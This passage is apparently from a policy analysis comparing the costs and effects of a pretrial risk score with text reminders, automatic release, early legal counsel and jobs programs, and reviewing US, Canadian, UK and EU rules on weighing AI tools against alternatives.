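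Many counties already hold the information they need, because staff look up past convictions to fill in the PSA. Using it to offer voluntary help also makes mistakes less harmful, since a wrong score would waste a place in a program, whereas at a bail hearing it can put someone in jail. Compulsory programs are riskier. In the mental health study, court-ordered treatment made people with a public attorney almost 20 percentage points more likely to fail probation.

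## What would a county get for the same money?

In October 2016 the Dane County board approved a $167,000 project to introduce the PSA, a risk score, according to The Madison Times' *Dane County Board Moves to Reform Criminal Justice System* (2016). The foundation behind the tool agreed to pay for two clerks to prepare the scores. Suppose another county has the same $167,000 and releases 10,000 defendants a year. It can buy the score, text reminders or places in a reentry program.

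### The assumptions

It's unclear how many years Dane County's money had to cover. The example treats it as one year's cost, which may overstate the score's cost, though pay has risen since 2016.

The 60 cents per case in the Santa Clara reminder trial covers only the messages. In *Improving Court Attendance*, Fishbane, McAuliffe and Li (2025) estimate that a reminder program costs a county with 10,000 cases $8,000 to $16,000 a year, based on one vendor's online prices. They wrote the guide for ideas42, a nonprofit that promotes reminders and helps courts set them up. They also cite a quote from the same vendor that includes a $15,000 setup fee, for a system ten times as large. Neither figure includes county staff, so the example adds half of a clerk's time to collect and correct phone numbers.

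For reentry, the example uses New York's temporary jobs program because a randomized trial measured its effect and the researchers published its cost. Newer programs are harder to use as examples. RAND (2026) reports promising reductions in criminal justice involvement among participants in a housing program but recommends that future evaluations compare participants with people on the waiting list.

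| Assumption | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People released, and hearings with a score | 10,000 | Invented |
| Budget | $167,000 | The Madison Times, treated as one year's cost |
| Messages | 10,000 × $0.60 = $6,000 | Chohlas-Wood and colleagues |
| Reminder software | $16,000 a year | Top of the range from Fishbane and colleagues |
| Setup | $15,000 ÷ 3 years = $5,000 | Vendor quote, spread over an invented three years |
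| Half a clerk | $167,000 ÷ 4 ≈ $42,000 | Invented workload at Dane County's cost per clerk |
| **Reminders in total** | **$69,000** | Sum of the four rows above |
| Temporary jobs | $167,000 ÷ $3,603 ≈ 46 places | Extra cost per person in the New York trial |

The example also assumes that every defendant has a working cellphone number and that Santa Clara's results carry over.

### What each option prevents

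| Outcome of reminders | People spared (95% interval) | Cost each, messages only | Cost each, all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first court date | 250 (90 to 410) | $24 | $276 |
| Any missed-court warrant | 310 (110 to 510) | $19 | $223 |
| Jail on such a warrant | 140 (20 to 260) | $43 | $493 |

Software and staff raise the cost of keeping one person out of jail from $43 to nearly $500. The interval is wide, and the full cost would be about $265 at one end and $3,450 at the other. If the county had phone numbers for only 66 percent of its defendants, as the Santa Clara office did, it would spare about 205 people a warrant at $327 each and 92 people jail at $728 each. More expensive software matters less. Fishbane and colleagues quote another system with a $125,000 setup fee and $21,000 a year in license fees, and with it, sparing one person a warrant would cost about $358.

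Reminders leave $98,000 of the budget unspent because the county runs out of people to text, so their low cost per outcome applies only to the money it can spend on them.

The estimate for the score has to be rougher because Danser and colleagues found no significant difference in missed court dates in Dane County but gave no rates for the two groups. Their measure is probably close to Santa Clara's, since Imai and colleagues explain that the same research group's Utah trial counted a missed date only if the court issued a warrant for it. If the Dane County trial covered 5,000 cases, split evenly, and about a fifth of defendants got such a warrant, as in Santa Clara, an estimated effect of zero would have a confidence interval of about 2.2 percentage points on either side.

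| | Reminders | Risk score | Temporary jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $69,000 | $167,000 | $166,000 |
| Outcome avoided | Missed-court warrant | Missed-court warrant | Jail or prison within three years |
| People spared, central estimate | 310 | 0 | 3 |
| People spared, most favorable end | 510 | 220 | 6 |
| Cost each, central estimate | $223 | Nobody spared | $52,000 |
| Cost each, most favorable end | $135 | $760 | $28,000 |

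Even at the most favorable end of its interval, the score costs more than three times as much per warrant avoided as reminders do at their central estimate. To match reminders, it would have to prevent warrants for about 750 people, a drop of 7.5 percentage points. That would be a relative reduction of 36 percent, which is close to the best result in any randomized trial of text reminders and well outside the Dane County trial's interval. If the $167,000 covered three years instead of one, the score would need an effect of 2.5 points, still slightly above the interval's upper end.

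For new arrests, the choice between the score and the jobs program is closer. The Dane County trial's one-point rise in new criminal activity would mean 100 more cases in the invented county, but its interval extends to a drop of about 1.5 points. A drop that large would prevent 150 cases at about $1,100 each, while the New York jobs program spent about $77,000 for each person it spared an arrest. The score would cost less per arrest prevented than the jobs program if it prevented just three arrests in 10,000 hearings, an effect far too small for any trial to detect. But on the Dane County figures alone, the chance that the score lowers arrests at all is about one in five.

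### What a missed date and a jail day are worth

Which option saves the county money depends on what a missed court date and a day in jail cost the government.

Fishbane and colleagues estimate that each missed court date costs the government $1,496. This includes the time of court staff and lawyers, issuing and clearing the warrant and, for a smaller share of people, arrest, booking and up to 24 hours in jail. The estimate comes from ideas42's own model, which draws on 15 published sources. According to the guide, a publication will follow and details are available on request. *No-Show No More* (2025), an ideas42 slide presentation, adds that the estimate is based on misdemeanor cases in which the court issued a warrant.

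The county should treat $1,496 as a high estimate. Much of it is staff time that the county pays for whether or not a defendant appears, so preventing a missed date frees some of that time but doesn't cut payroll. The arrest and jail costs may also be too high for minor cases. Emanuel and Ho used their reminder trial to measure how missing court affects people and found no effect on arrests. In lower-level cases, a missed date raised the fines and fees people paid by about $80. In the guide, the cost to the person is $1,394, including lost wages, lost bail and missed benefits.

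The guide's estimate of total savings is even more optimistic, at $1.75 million a year for a county with 10,000 cases. At $1,496 per missed date, that would require preventing about 1,170 missed dates. Santa Clara's results would spare 310 people a warrant over the whole trial. Some of those people would have missed more than one date, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) uses a lower figure of $560, an earlier researcher's estimate of the cost of a minor court hearing. Even that may be too high, because a court can sometimes settle a minor case without the defendant present.

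Albright puts the cost of jail at $35.95 a day, the midpoint of two figures that Kentucky's corrections department published for 2016–17. Vera's figures for Washington State in 2009 come to about $9.50 a day in the short run and $59 in the long run. *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release* (Severson, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of roughly $9 a day for monitoring a released defendant by GPS. At Vera's short-run figure, a county that put everyone it released on a monitor would save almost nothing.

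The table below shows the government's savings from each option minus its cost, counting one kind of saving at a time. The reminder figures are again based on the assumption that each jailing avoided saves ten days. The jobs program figures are based on the trial's uncertain estimate of 14 fewer days behind bars per person.

| Savings counted | Reminders | Score, central estimate | Score, most favorable end | Temporary jobs |
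|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dates at $1,496 | $395,000 gain | $167,000 loss | $162,000 gain | $166,000 loss |
| Missed dates at $560 | $105,000 gain | $167,000 loss | $44,000 loss | $166,000 loss |
| Jail days at $59 | $14,000 gain | $167,000 loss | Unknown | $128,000 loss |
| Jail days at $36 | $19,000 loss | $167,000 loss | Unknown | $143,000 loss |
| Jail days at $9.50 | $56,000 loss | $167,000 loss | Unknown | $160,000 loss |

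Reminders rank first in every row that has estimates for the other options, but they pay for themselves only if a missed date costs the government more than $223. Jail savings alone probably won't cover their cost, because saving 1,400 days a year frees fewer than four beds, too few for the county to close a housing unit. Choosing between the score and the jobs program is harder, since their order depends on which outcome the county counts and which end of the interval it believes. The jobs program also looks better if public agencies need the work its crews do, as they did in New York.

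The "unknown" entries could change the ranking. Danser and colleagues don't report how large a change in jail time their trial could have missed. At $36 a day, the score would pay for itself by saving about 4,600 days in jail, or 11 hours per hearing. An effect of that size would be hard to detect when some defendants stay a few hours and others stay for months.

### Releasing people before trial

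The comparison so far leaves out what may be a county's main reason for buying a score, which is to have judges release more people without raising the risk to the public. Reminders can't help with that because they go out after the judge has decided. In the invented county, Utah's 5.3-point rise in release without cash bail would mean 530 more people released that way each year, at about $315 each.

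For this aim, the county should compare the score with other ways of getting people released. Kentucky tried one between 2013 and 2017, and Albright's 2025 study measures the result. People arrested for certain misdemeanors, such as shoplifting or driving without a license, left jail on a promise to return to court, without paying money or needing a judge to review the case. The state excluded violent and sexual offenses.

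Albright compared eligible and ineligible cases in 99 counties before and after each county adopted the program. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and their release decisions did move together before adoption. The share of eligible cases released on a promise to return rose by 50 percentage points, from about 20 percent. Time in detention fell by 43 percent, about 21 hours per person. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points, from 10.7 percent. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant, with an interval from a 0.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise.

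About 21 percent of Kentucky's cases qualified. If the same share of the invented county's 10,000 defendants did, the program would have these effects:

| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jail time avoided | 2,100 × 20.7 hours | About 1,810 days |
| Additional missed court dates | 2,100 × 3.3% | 69 |
| Additional people rearrested | 2,100 × 0.7% | 15 (from 6 fewer to 35 more) |
| Jail savings | 1,810 × $35.95 | $65,000 |
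| Cost of missed dates at $560 | 69 × $560 | $39,000 |
| Cost of missed dates at $1,496 | 69 × $1,496 | $103,000 |

Automatic release saves the government money if a missed court date costs less than about $940. It would lose money at $1,496, the figure that makes reminders look profitable, so a county can't use the higher figure to argue for reminders and the lower one to argue for release. These calculations leave out the harm from any additional crime and the value of those 1,810 days to the people who spend them at home.

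A county could also combine automatic release with reminders. Texting the 2,100 people the program released would prevent about 65 missed-court warrants at Santa Clara's rate, nearly as many as the 69 missed dates the program would add. This assumes the two effects are additive, which neither study tested.

Kentucky's program also used risk scores, however. To qualify, a person needed a combined PSA score below 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. Staff added the missed-court score to the new-arrest score, a practice the PSA's core requirements now forbid. In December 2017 the state switched to rules based on the separate scores. The study therefore compares using a score as advice to a judge with using it as part of a fixed rule.

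Only about 34 percent of cases involved eligible charges, while 75 percent involved low enough scores, so the charge list excluded more cases than the score did. A county without the PSA could combine the charge list with a short check of the person's record, such as any missed court dates in the past two years. That would be cheaper than hiring two clerks, but Albright's results can't be used to estimate how many more people would miss court or be rearrested under it.

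The rule's main advantage over a score is that it doesn't depend on judges changing their minds. Before the program, judges had released only a fifth of these low-risk people on a promise to return. But the rule covers fewer people. The share of eligible people given cash bail fell by about 21 percentage points, which would be roughly 430 people in the invented county, compared with the 530 implied by the Utah trial. A county whose judges require cash from most defendants, including those facing felonies, might therefore get more releases from a score, if its judges respond as Utah's did.

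The Dane County researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants respond to bail, but Albright's results suggest that money bail may affect court attendance more than that, at least for minor charges. Among Kentucky defendants who no longer had to pay, Albright estimates that 12 percent of those who would otherwise have come to court missed it, and 4.6 percent of those who would otherwise have avoided a new arrest were rearrested. If bail does have a larger effect, a score could help somewhat more. For defendants who would have owed money only if they missed court, automatic release had almost no effect on behavior and got them out faster.

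A cost per missed date also leaves out fairness. Dane County adopted the PSA partly to reduce racial disparities, according to Currin, and the trial found no effect on them. In October 2025, Black people made up 5 percent of the county's population and 51 percent of the people in its jail. In Kentucky, the gap between Black and white defendants in the use of money bail fell from 10 percentage points to 2 among eligible cases. The effect across all cases was much smaller, because most people didn't qualify and Black defendants were slightly less likely to qualify.

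Giving people a lawyer soon after arrest can get them out of jail sooner without using a risk score. Public defenders in Santa Clara County piloted this approach, and California Policy Lab's *Providing Early Legal Counsel Reduces Jail Time and Improves Case Outcomes* reports that participants spent an average of 6 days in jail, compared with 29 days for similar people booked on days when the service wasn't running. J-PAL cautions that the pilot was small and not randomized. Even if the effect were several times smaller, it would still be larger than the 21 hours per person that Kentucky's program saved.

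### When the county already sends reminders

For a county that already has both reminders and the PSA, as Dane County does, the question is what additional money would achieve, starting with the defendants its texts don't reach.

Enrolling everyone automatically, as Currin recommends, is probably the cheapest step. If the county has to keep its sign-up rule, it can at least ask people when they are in front of an officer. According to ideas42, the number of people signing up for reminders in Buncombe County, North Carolina, rose from 274 in 2022 to 3,315 in 2023, after staff began offering reminders at jail booking and the county advertised them. About half of the people asked at booking agreed.

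The county can also text people after they miss court. In a study cited by Fishbane and colleagues, 24.3 percent of people who got no messages had an open warrant 30 days after their court date, compared with 20.5 percent of those who got a message only afterwards and 16.6 percent of those who got messages both before and after. Many people stay away after a missed date because they expect to be arrested at the courthouse. A promise not to arrest them there costs very little. Kansas City's municipal court reports that many more people came to its walk-in sessions once it made that promise, though its report isn't a controlled comparison.

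These steps are cheap, so most of the $98,000 would still be available. The people who keep missing court are harder to help, because another message won't provide childcare or a place to sleep.

Funding the score after reminders doesn't strengthen the case for it, because reminders have already prevented some of the missed court dates it might have helped with. It would have to justify its cost by saving jail days, and it would need to save 4,600, about two and a half times as many as Kentucky's automatic release would save in this county. A county that already pays for the PSA could instead use it as Kentucky did, releasing people with low scores and minor charges without a hearing. This would take little new money but would probably require a change in court rules. In Kentucky, the state supreme court made that change.

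The early lawyers might be a better use of the $98,000, if the pilot's results hold up. If the money paid for one lawyer, 23 fewer days in jail at $36 a day would save about $830 per client, so the lawyer would have to help about 120 people a year to cover the cost. At the short-run saving of $9.50 a day, the lawyer would have to help about 450, probably more than one lawyer could see soon after arrest. The county would then have to decide what 23 days out of jail are worth to the people themselves.

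## Do agencies make this comparison, and could they move the money?

A county that compares a score with reminders and early access to a lawyer does so voluntarily. Most official guidance on AI in government mentions alternatives, but it rarely calls for an estimate of what one would cost.

### What the rules ask for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In its *AI RMF Core* (2023), NIST expects organizations to take into account "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" to make harm smaller or less likely. A county worried that using a score might lead it to jail the wrong people could therefore consider text reminders, but it wouldn't have to ask whether the money for the score would do more good elsewhere. NIST also wants organizations to compare benefits and costs with "appropriate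 benchmarks" but doesn't specify which ones.

While NIST was drafting the framework, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, asked for "more substantial guidance" on whether to deploy AI at all. In the framework's online Playbook, NIST suggests looking for "non-AI or non-technology alternatives" that would be more trustworthy, but organizations can adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. NIST is now revising the framework.

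The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, can issue binding instructions. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) told agencies to write an impact assessment before using AI that affected people's rights or safety. If an agency couldn't measure the expected benefit, it was supposed to show that AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies". An agency that could measure a benefit, such as shorter waiting times, didn't have to show this.

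In April 2025 OMB replaced this memo with M-25-21, which requires agencies to assess the benefit of "high-impact" AI "as compared to existing agency processes" and to add "a summary of direct costs associated and expected savings, if any". Agencies don't have to compare the AI with anything beyond those existing processes. The old memo did mention alternatives, but it didn't require agencies to report what they would cost.

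Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, stress how much the two memos share, including the rule that an agency must stop using AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices. Both memos define AI broadly enough to include simple regression models, so an agency couldn't avoid the rules by calling a score like the PSA too basic. OMB presumes that AI used for bail and pretrial release is high-impact, but only when the AI is "a principal basis" for a decision, and an agency could argue that a score a judge may ignore doesn't qualify. The memo binds only executive agencies, so county courts don't have to follow it.

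Canada's Treasury Board requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they automate a decision about a person or business. Departments must say whether they considered a process without automation and why they preferred automation. They can answer in a few sentences and don't have to give a price.

The British Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, comes closest to the comparison in the last section. Officials start with a long list of ways to reach an objective and cut it to a shortlist, which must include carrying on as before and doing the minimum. They then estimate the costs and benefits of each shortlisted option. The Green Book covers spending proposals in general, so a department buying a decision tool should already be comparing it with services. But if officials define the objective as "better risk prediction",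 the long list won't include reminders.

Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk AI systems. They will have to describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs, but they won't have to consider an alternative.

| Rule | Who follows it | Alternative | Must they price the alternative? |
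|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Volunteers | Non-AI methods, to reduce harm | No |
| M-24-10 (replaced) | Federal agencies | Other strategies, if benefits can't be measured | No |
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Existing process | No, only the AI |
| Canada's assessment | Federal departments | Process without automation | No |
| UK Green Book | Central government | Shortlist of options | Yes |
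| EU rights assessment | Public bodies and some companies | None | No |

### Do agencies comply?

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 of them as high-impact. Agencies decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although they had been presumed to be. The comparison with existing processes therefore applies to about one federal use in eight.

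Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies about their compliance, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixed record. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and pulled back four others. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Justice Department, which runs the federal prisons, had posted no update.

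Which AI uses count as high-impact is open to dispute. The Small Business Administration reported none in the spring, and in September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes hiring and pre-employment screening, but the Office of Personnel Management advised in August that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

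None of this shows whether agencies compared their AI with any alternative. OMB makes them publish inventories, waivers and decisions to reclassify, but not the impact assessments that contain the comparison. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an agency made the comparison carefully or copied a sentence from the vendor's marketing material. Even the required disclosures can be poor. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency fell short of the administration's own minimal standards.

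Agencies also have little record of their past purchases to use in a comparison. Lyskawa (2026), in *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements*, reports that Congress's audit office found that agencies don't systematically collect lessons from the AI they buy.

The officials in charge have reasons to favor adoption. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes each agency's chief AI officer as one of the government's "change agents and AI advocates". That officer also oversees compliance with the risk rules. OMB requires a reviewer who took no part in developing the system, but that reviewer also works for the agency.

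### What Dane County did after its trial

Dane County was better placed than almost anywhere to compare a score with reminders, because it had both and a randomized trial had found that its score produced no detectable change in missed court dates. In 2026 its Office of Justice Reform published Currin's review of missed court dates, which recommends automatically enrolling defendants in text reminders.

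Currin doesn't propose keeping, changing or ending the PSA, or replacing it with text messages, and never compares its cost with that of reminders. The review describes the PSA as one of the sources that hearing officers use when it is available. It cites the trial once, for the finding that the score neither improved nor worsened racial disparities. It doesn't mention the trial's result on missed court dates, although missed court dates are the subject of the review.

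The county can't make the main change alone, because the texts come from the state's court records system and Currin lists their format as a state-level decision. The local proposals are cheap and include adding a code to hearing notices that links to the sign-up form, and displaying the form more prominently on the court's website, where it is hard to find.

Currin also suggests expanding the county's Pretrial Services, whose social workers supervise about 4 percent of people awaiting trial, mostly those at higher risk. Its director put their court appearance rate at around 93 percent. That is encouraging, but Currin doesn't estimate how often the same people would have appeared without supervision or what the expansion would cost. All ten officials and community members Currin interviewed brought up transportation, so the review suggests bus passes or gas cards. It doesn't discuss the Seattle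 trial, in which free transit didn't reduce missed court dates.

### Could the money move?

A county often can't spend the $167,000 for a score on something else, although the last section assumed it could. In Dane County, the foundation behind the PSA had agreed to pay for the two clerks, so the county would have lost that money if it had turned down the score. The county could still have asked the foundation to pay for reminders instead, and it had to make that choice itself once the grant ended.

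Sometimes a legislature has already made the choice for the agency. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, studied a sentencing risk tool that a 2010 Pennsylvania law required the state's sentencing commission to develop. The commission received more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile, and its staff told Pruss that they had to proceed anyway. The tool prompts judges to order background reports from county probation departments, which got no extra money to write them. One probation officer called it "another unfunded mandate". The commission could not have spent the money on a service instead, so the legislature needed to make the comparison before it passed the law.

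Savings can also go to a different office from the one that pays. In Tulsa County, Oklahoma, people jailed for missing court stayed 15 days on average, at a cost of nearly $1.2 million, according to research that Currin summarizes. The county ran its new reminder system through the public defender's office. If reminders keep some people out of jail, the jail saves money, but the public defender still pays for the system.

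These obstacles change a tool's cost more than the method. Suppose a score costs $100,000 a year and prevents 50 missed court dates. A grant that the county can't use for anything else covers $40,000. Another $35,000 pays for part of the time of a clerk the court will employ either way. If the county rejected the score, it could spend only the $25,000 license fee on something else.

| Costs counted | Total | Cost per missed date avoided |
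|---|---|---|
| Everything | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| License and clerk's time | $60,000 | $1,200 |
| License only | $25,000 | $500 |

The middle row is usually the fairest for the county because, although the clerk's salary won't fall, the clerk could spend those hours correcting defendants' phone numbers. Even the lowest figure is more than twice the last section's estimate for reminders, which was $223 per warrant avoided. If the score had prevented 300 missed dates, the license and the clerk's time would have cost $200 for each, and the county would have been right to accept the grant and use the score.

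An agency that can't move money should make the comparison for the part of the budget it controls, and pass the full figure to whoever controls the rest. In a county, that is often the board, which funds both the jail and the court staff. The best time to do this is before a grant application or contract renewal, when the largest share of the cost can still be avoided.

### Can anyone always name a better alternative?

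A critic who wants to argue against a tool can compare it with whichever program makes it look worst. A county might do more good per dollar by buying malaria nets for another continent, but that doesn't help its judges decide whether to use a score. An agency that required every purchase to beat every imaginable alternative would never buy anything.

The search also favors lucky results. In the Santa Clara reminder trial, the estimated 2.5-point fall in warrants had a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is the typical size of a chance error. If researchers tested five services with the same true effect in trials of that size, the best-looking one would, on average, appear almost a full percentage point better than it was. A critic who picks the winner afterwards will therefore tend to compare the tool with an overestimate of what that service can do.

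Settling on a short list of alternatives before anyone sees the tool's results deals with most of this. For a bail score, a county could list the current system, a written rule releasing people on minor charges, wider use of reminders, and lawyers soon after arrest. The county could adopt each of these itself, perhaps with a change in court rules. Each aims at an outcome the score is meant to improve, and researchers have measured its effect in a real court. Before a company submits its evidence on a new drug, England's health assessor, NICE, similarly decides which existing treatments the drug must be compared with.

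The measured effect matters because plausible services fail too. Hennepin County, Minnesota, offered free rides to public defenders' clients after many warrants were issued for missed court dates. Currin reports that riders canceled 46 percent of the rides and that only 36 percent were completed on time. Public defenders also had to enter each client's details by hand. An agency that knew only that defendants lacked transportation might have ranked free rides first.

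A list of alternatives can still be biased. A vendor would leave reminders off it, and an opponent of the score would include only the most successful program. Someone other than the tool's sponsor should therefore write the list and publish the reasons for each choice. The effort should also fit the purchase, since a county deciding on a $25,000 license can't justify a $50,000 study. A page of published trial results and local prices would be enough, as long as the agency examines every option as closely as the software. Otherwise, the comparison will favor the alternatives.

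### Abandon the tool, redesign it or keep it?

Pruss argues that if a risk score loses a fair comparison, agencies should stop using risk assessment altogether, because the tools use scarce resources and haven't shown benefits in practice. The Pennsylvania case supports the point about benefits. Only one of the 15 judges interviewed said they regularly consulted the tool, and it had never changed that judge's decision to order a report. The commission's own early analysis found no effect on sentencing.

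The claim about resources is harder to judge because Pruss gives no dollar figures. Most of the cost seems to have come from the decade of development, and abandoning the tool wouldn't recover that money. The tool cost little to run because judges ignored it. One probation officer had feared a surge in requests for reports and was relieved when none came. The resource argument is therefore strongest before an agency builds a tool, or when the tool needs permanent staff.

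Pennsylvania's tool also doesn't represent all risk assessment tools. Its final version shows judges either a box suggesting that they get more information or a note that none is needed. In Utah, judges who saw the PSA required cash bail from fewer people, and a general case for abolishing these tools has to weigh that benefit. The replacements Pruss favors include ending cash bail and releasing elderly prisoners, which are mainly changes in law that a legislature could make without the tool's budget. Pruss's better point may be the political one, that the tool satisfied the legislature's mandate and gave the impression that the state had done something about mass incarceration. If that reduced the pressure on lawmakers to act, the harm could far outweigh the money spent on the software, but the interviews can't show that it did.

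In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue that debates about the bias and accuracy of risk scores miss the main question, which is what the scores are for. They want machine learning to help find factors that might drive crime, which researchers would then examine with methods designed to identify causes. The aim would be to reduce a person's risk instead of scoring it. The Dane County estimate that bail changes the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants supports their argument, since even a perfect forecast is of little use to a judge with no effective response.

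But finding causes is harder than finding patterns. In a San Francisco study of 3,699 cases, which Currin also summarizes, people with housing needs were more likely to miss court. Housing help might reduce missed court dates, or addiction might cause both problems. In surveys, transportation looked like a cause, but free transit made no difference in Seattle. The approach of Barabas and colleagues therefore depends on trials of services, and many of those trials will fail, as most of the large reentry trials did. The approach also doesn't rule out prediction, because a county with an effective service may still need a score to decide who gets a place.

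Redesign is attractive when the fault is easy to see. In Dane County, the table that turned scores into bail recommendations was stricter than the hearing officers, and the county could rewrite it without changing the score. Redesign went worse in Pennsylvania. After public criticism, the commission stopped showing judges the detailed risk figures and dropped a violent crime scale that produced too many false alarms. Both changes answered real objections, but they left a tool that did less harm and was of no use to judges. More detail might not have made it useful. Some counties already gave judges a fuller assessment of risks and needs, but judges told Pruss that even reports containing it never dramatically changed their minds about a sentence.

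A redesigned score should therefore be compared with the non-AI alternatives again, with its new costs included, and funded only if it does better. The county could give it a fixed budget and an end date, and show it in half of cases, as Dane County did. Otherwise the county can justify paying for the score indefinitely by saying that it is being improved.

The last option is to keep the tool that lost the comparison as low-cost infrastructure. Lucas County, Ohio, uses PSA scores to find people it can release before their first hearing, identify cases that might end early, and set levels of supervision. After it adopted these practices, the rate of missed court dates fell from 30 to 24 percent. But the county expanded its court reminders in the same period, and the share of people released before trial fell from 86 to 80 percent, so the scores may explain little of the improvement.

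Keeping a tool makes sense if someone can name what it is used for and the running cost is small. The PSA's software is free, but a clerk to prepare the scores costs about $83,500 a year at Dane County's 2016 price. The county should ask whether that clerk does more good preparing scores or trying to reach defendants whose phone numbers no longer work. If the clerk has to look up criminal records for the prosecutor and the defense anyway, adding the score takes a few more minutes and the county can reasonably keep it. If the score is the only reason for the job, the county should move the clerk to other work.
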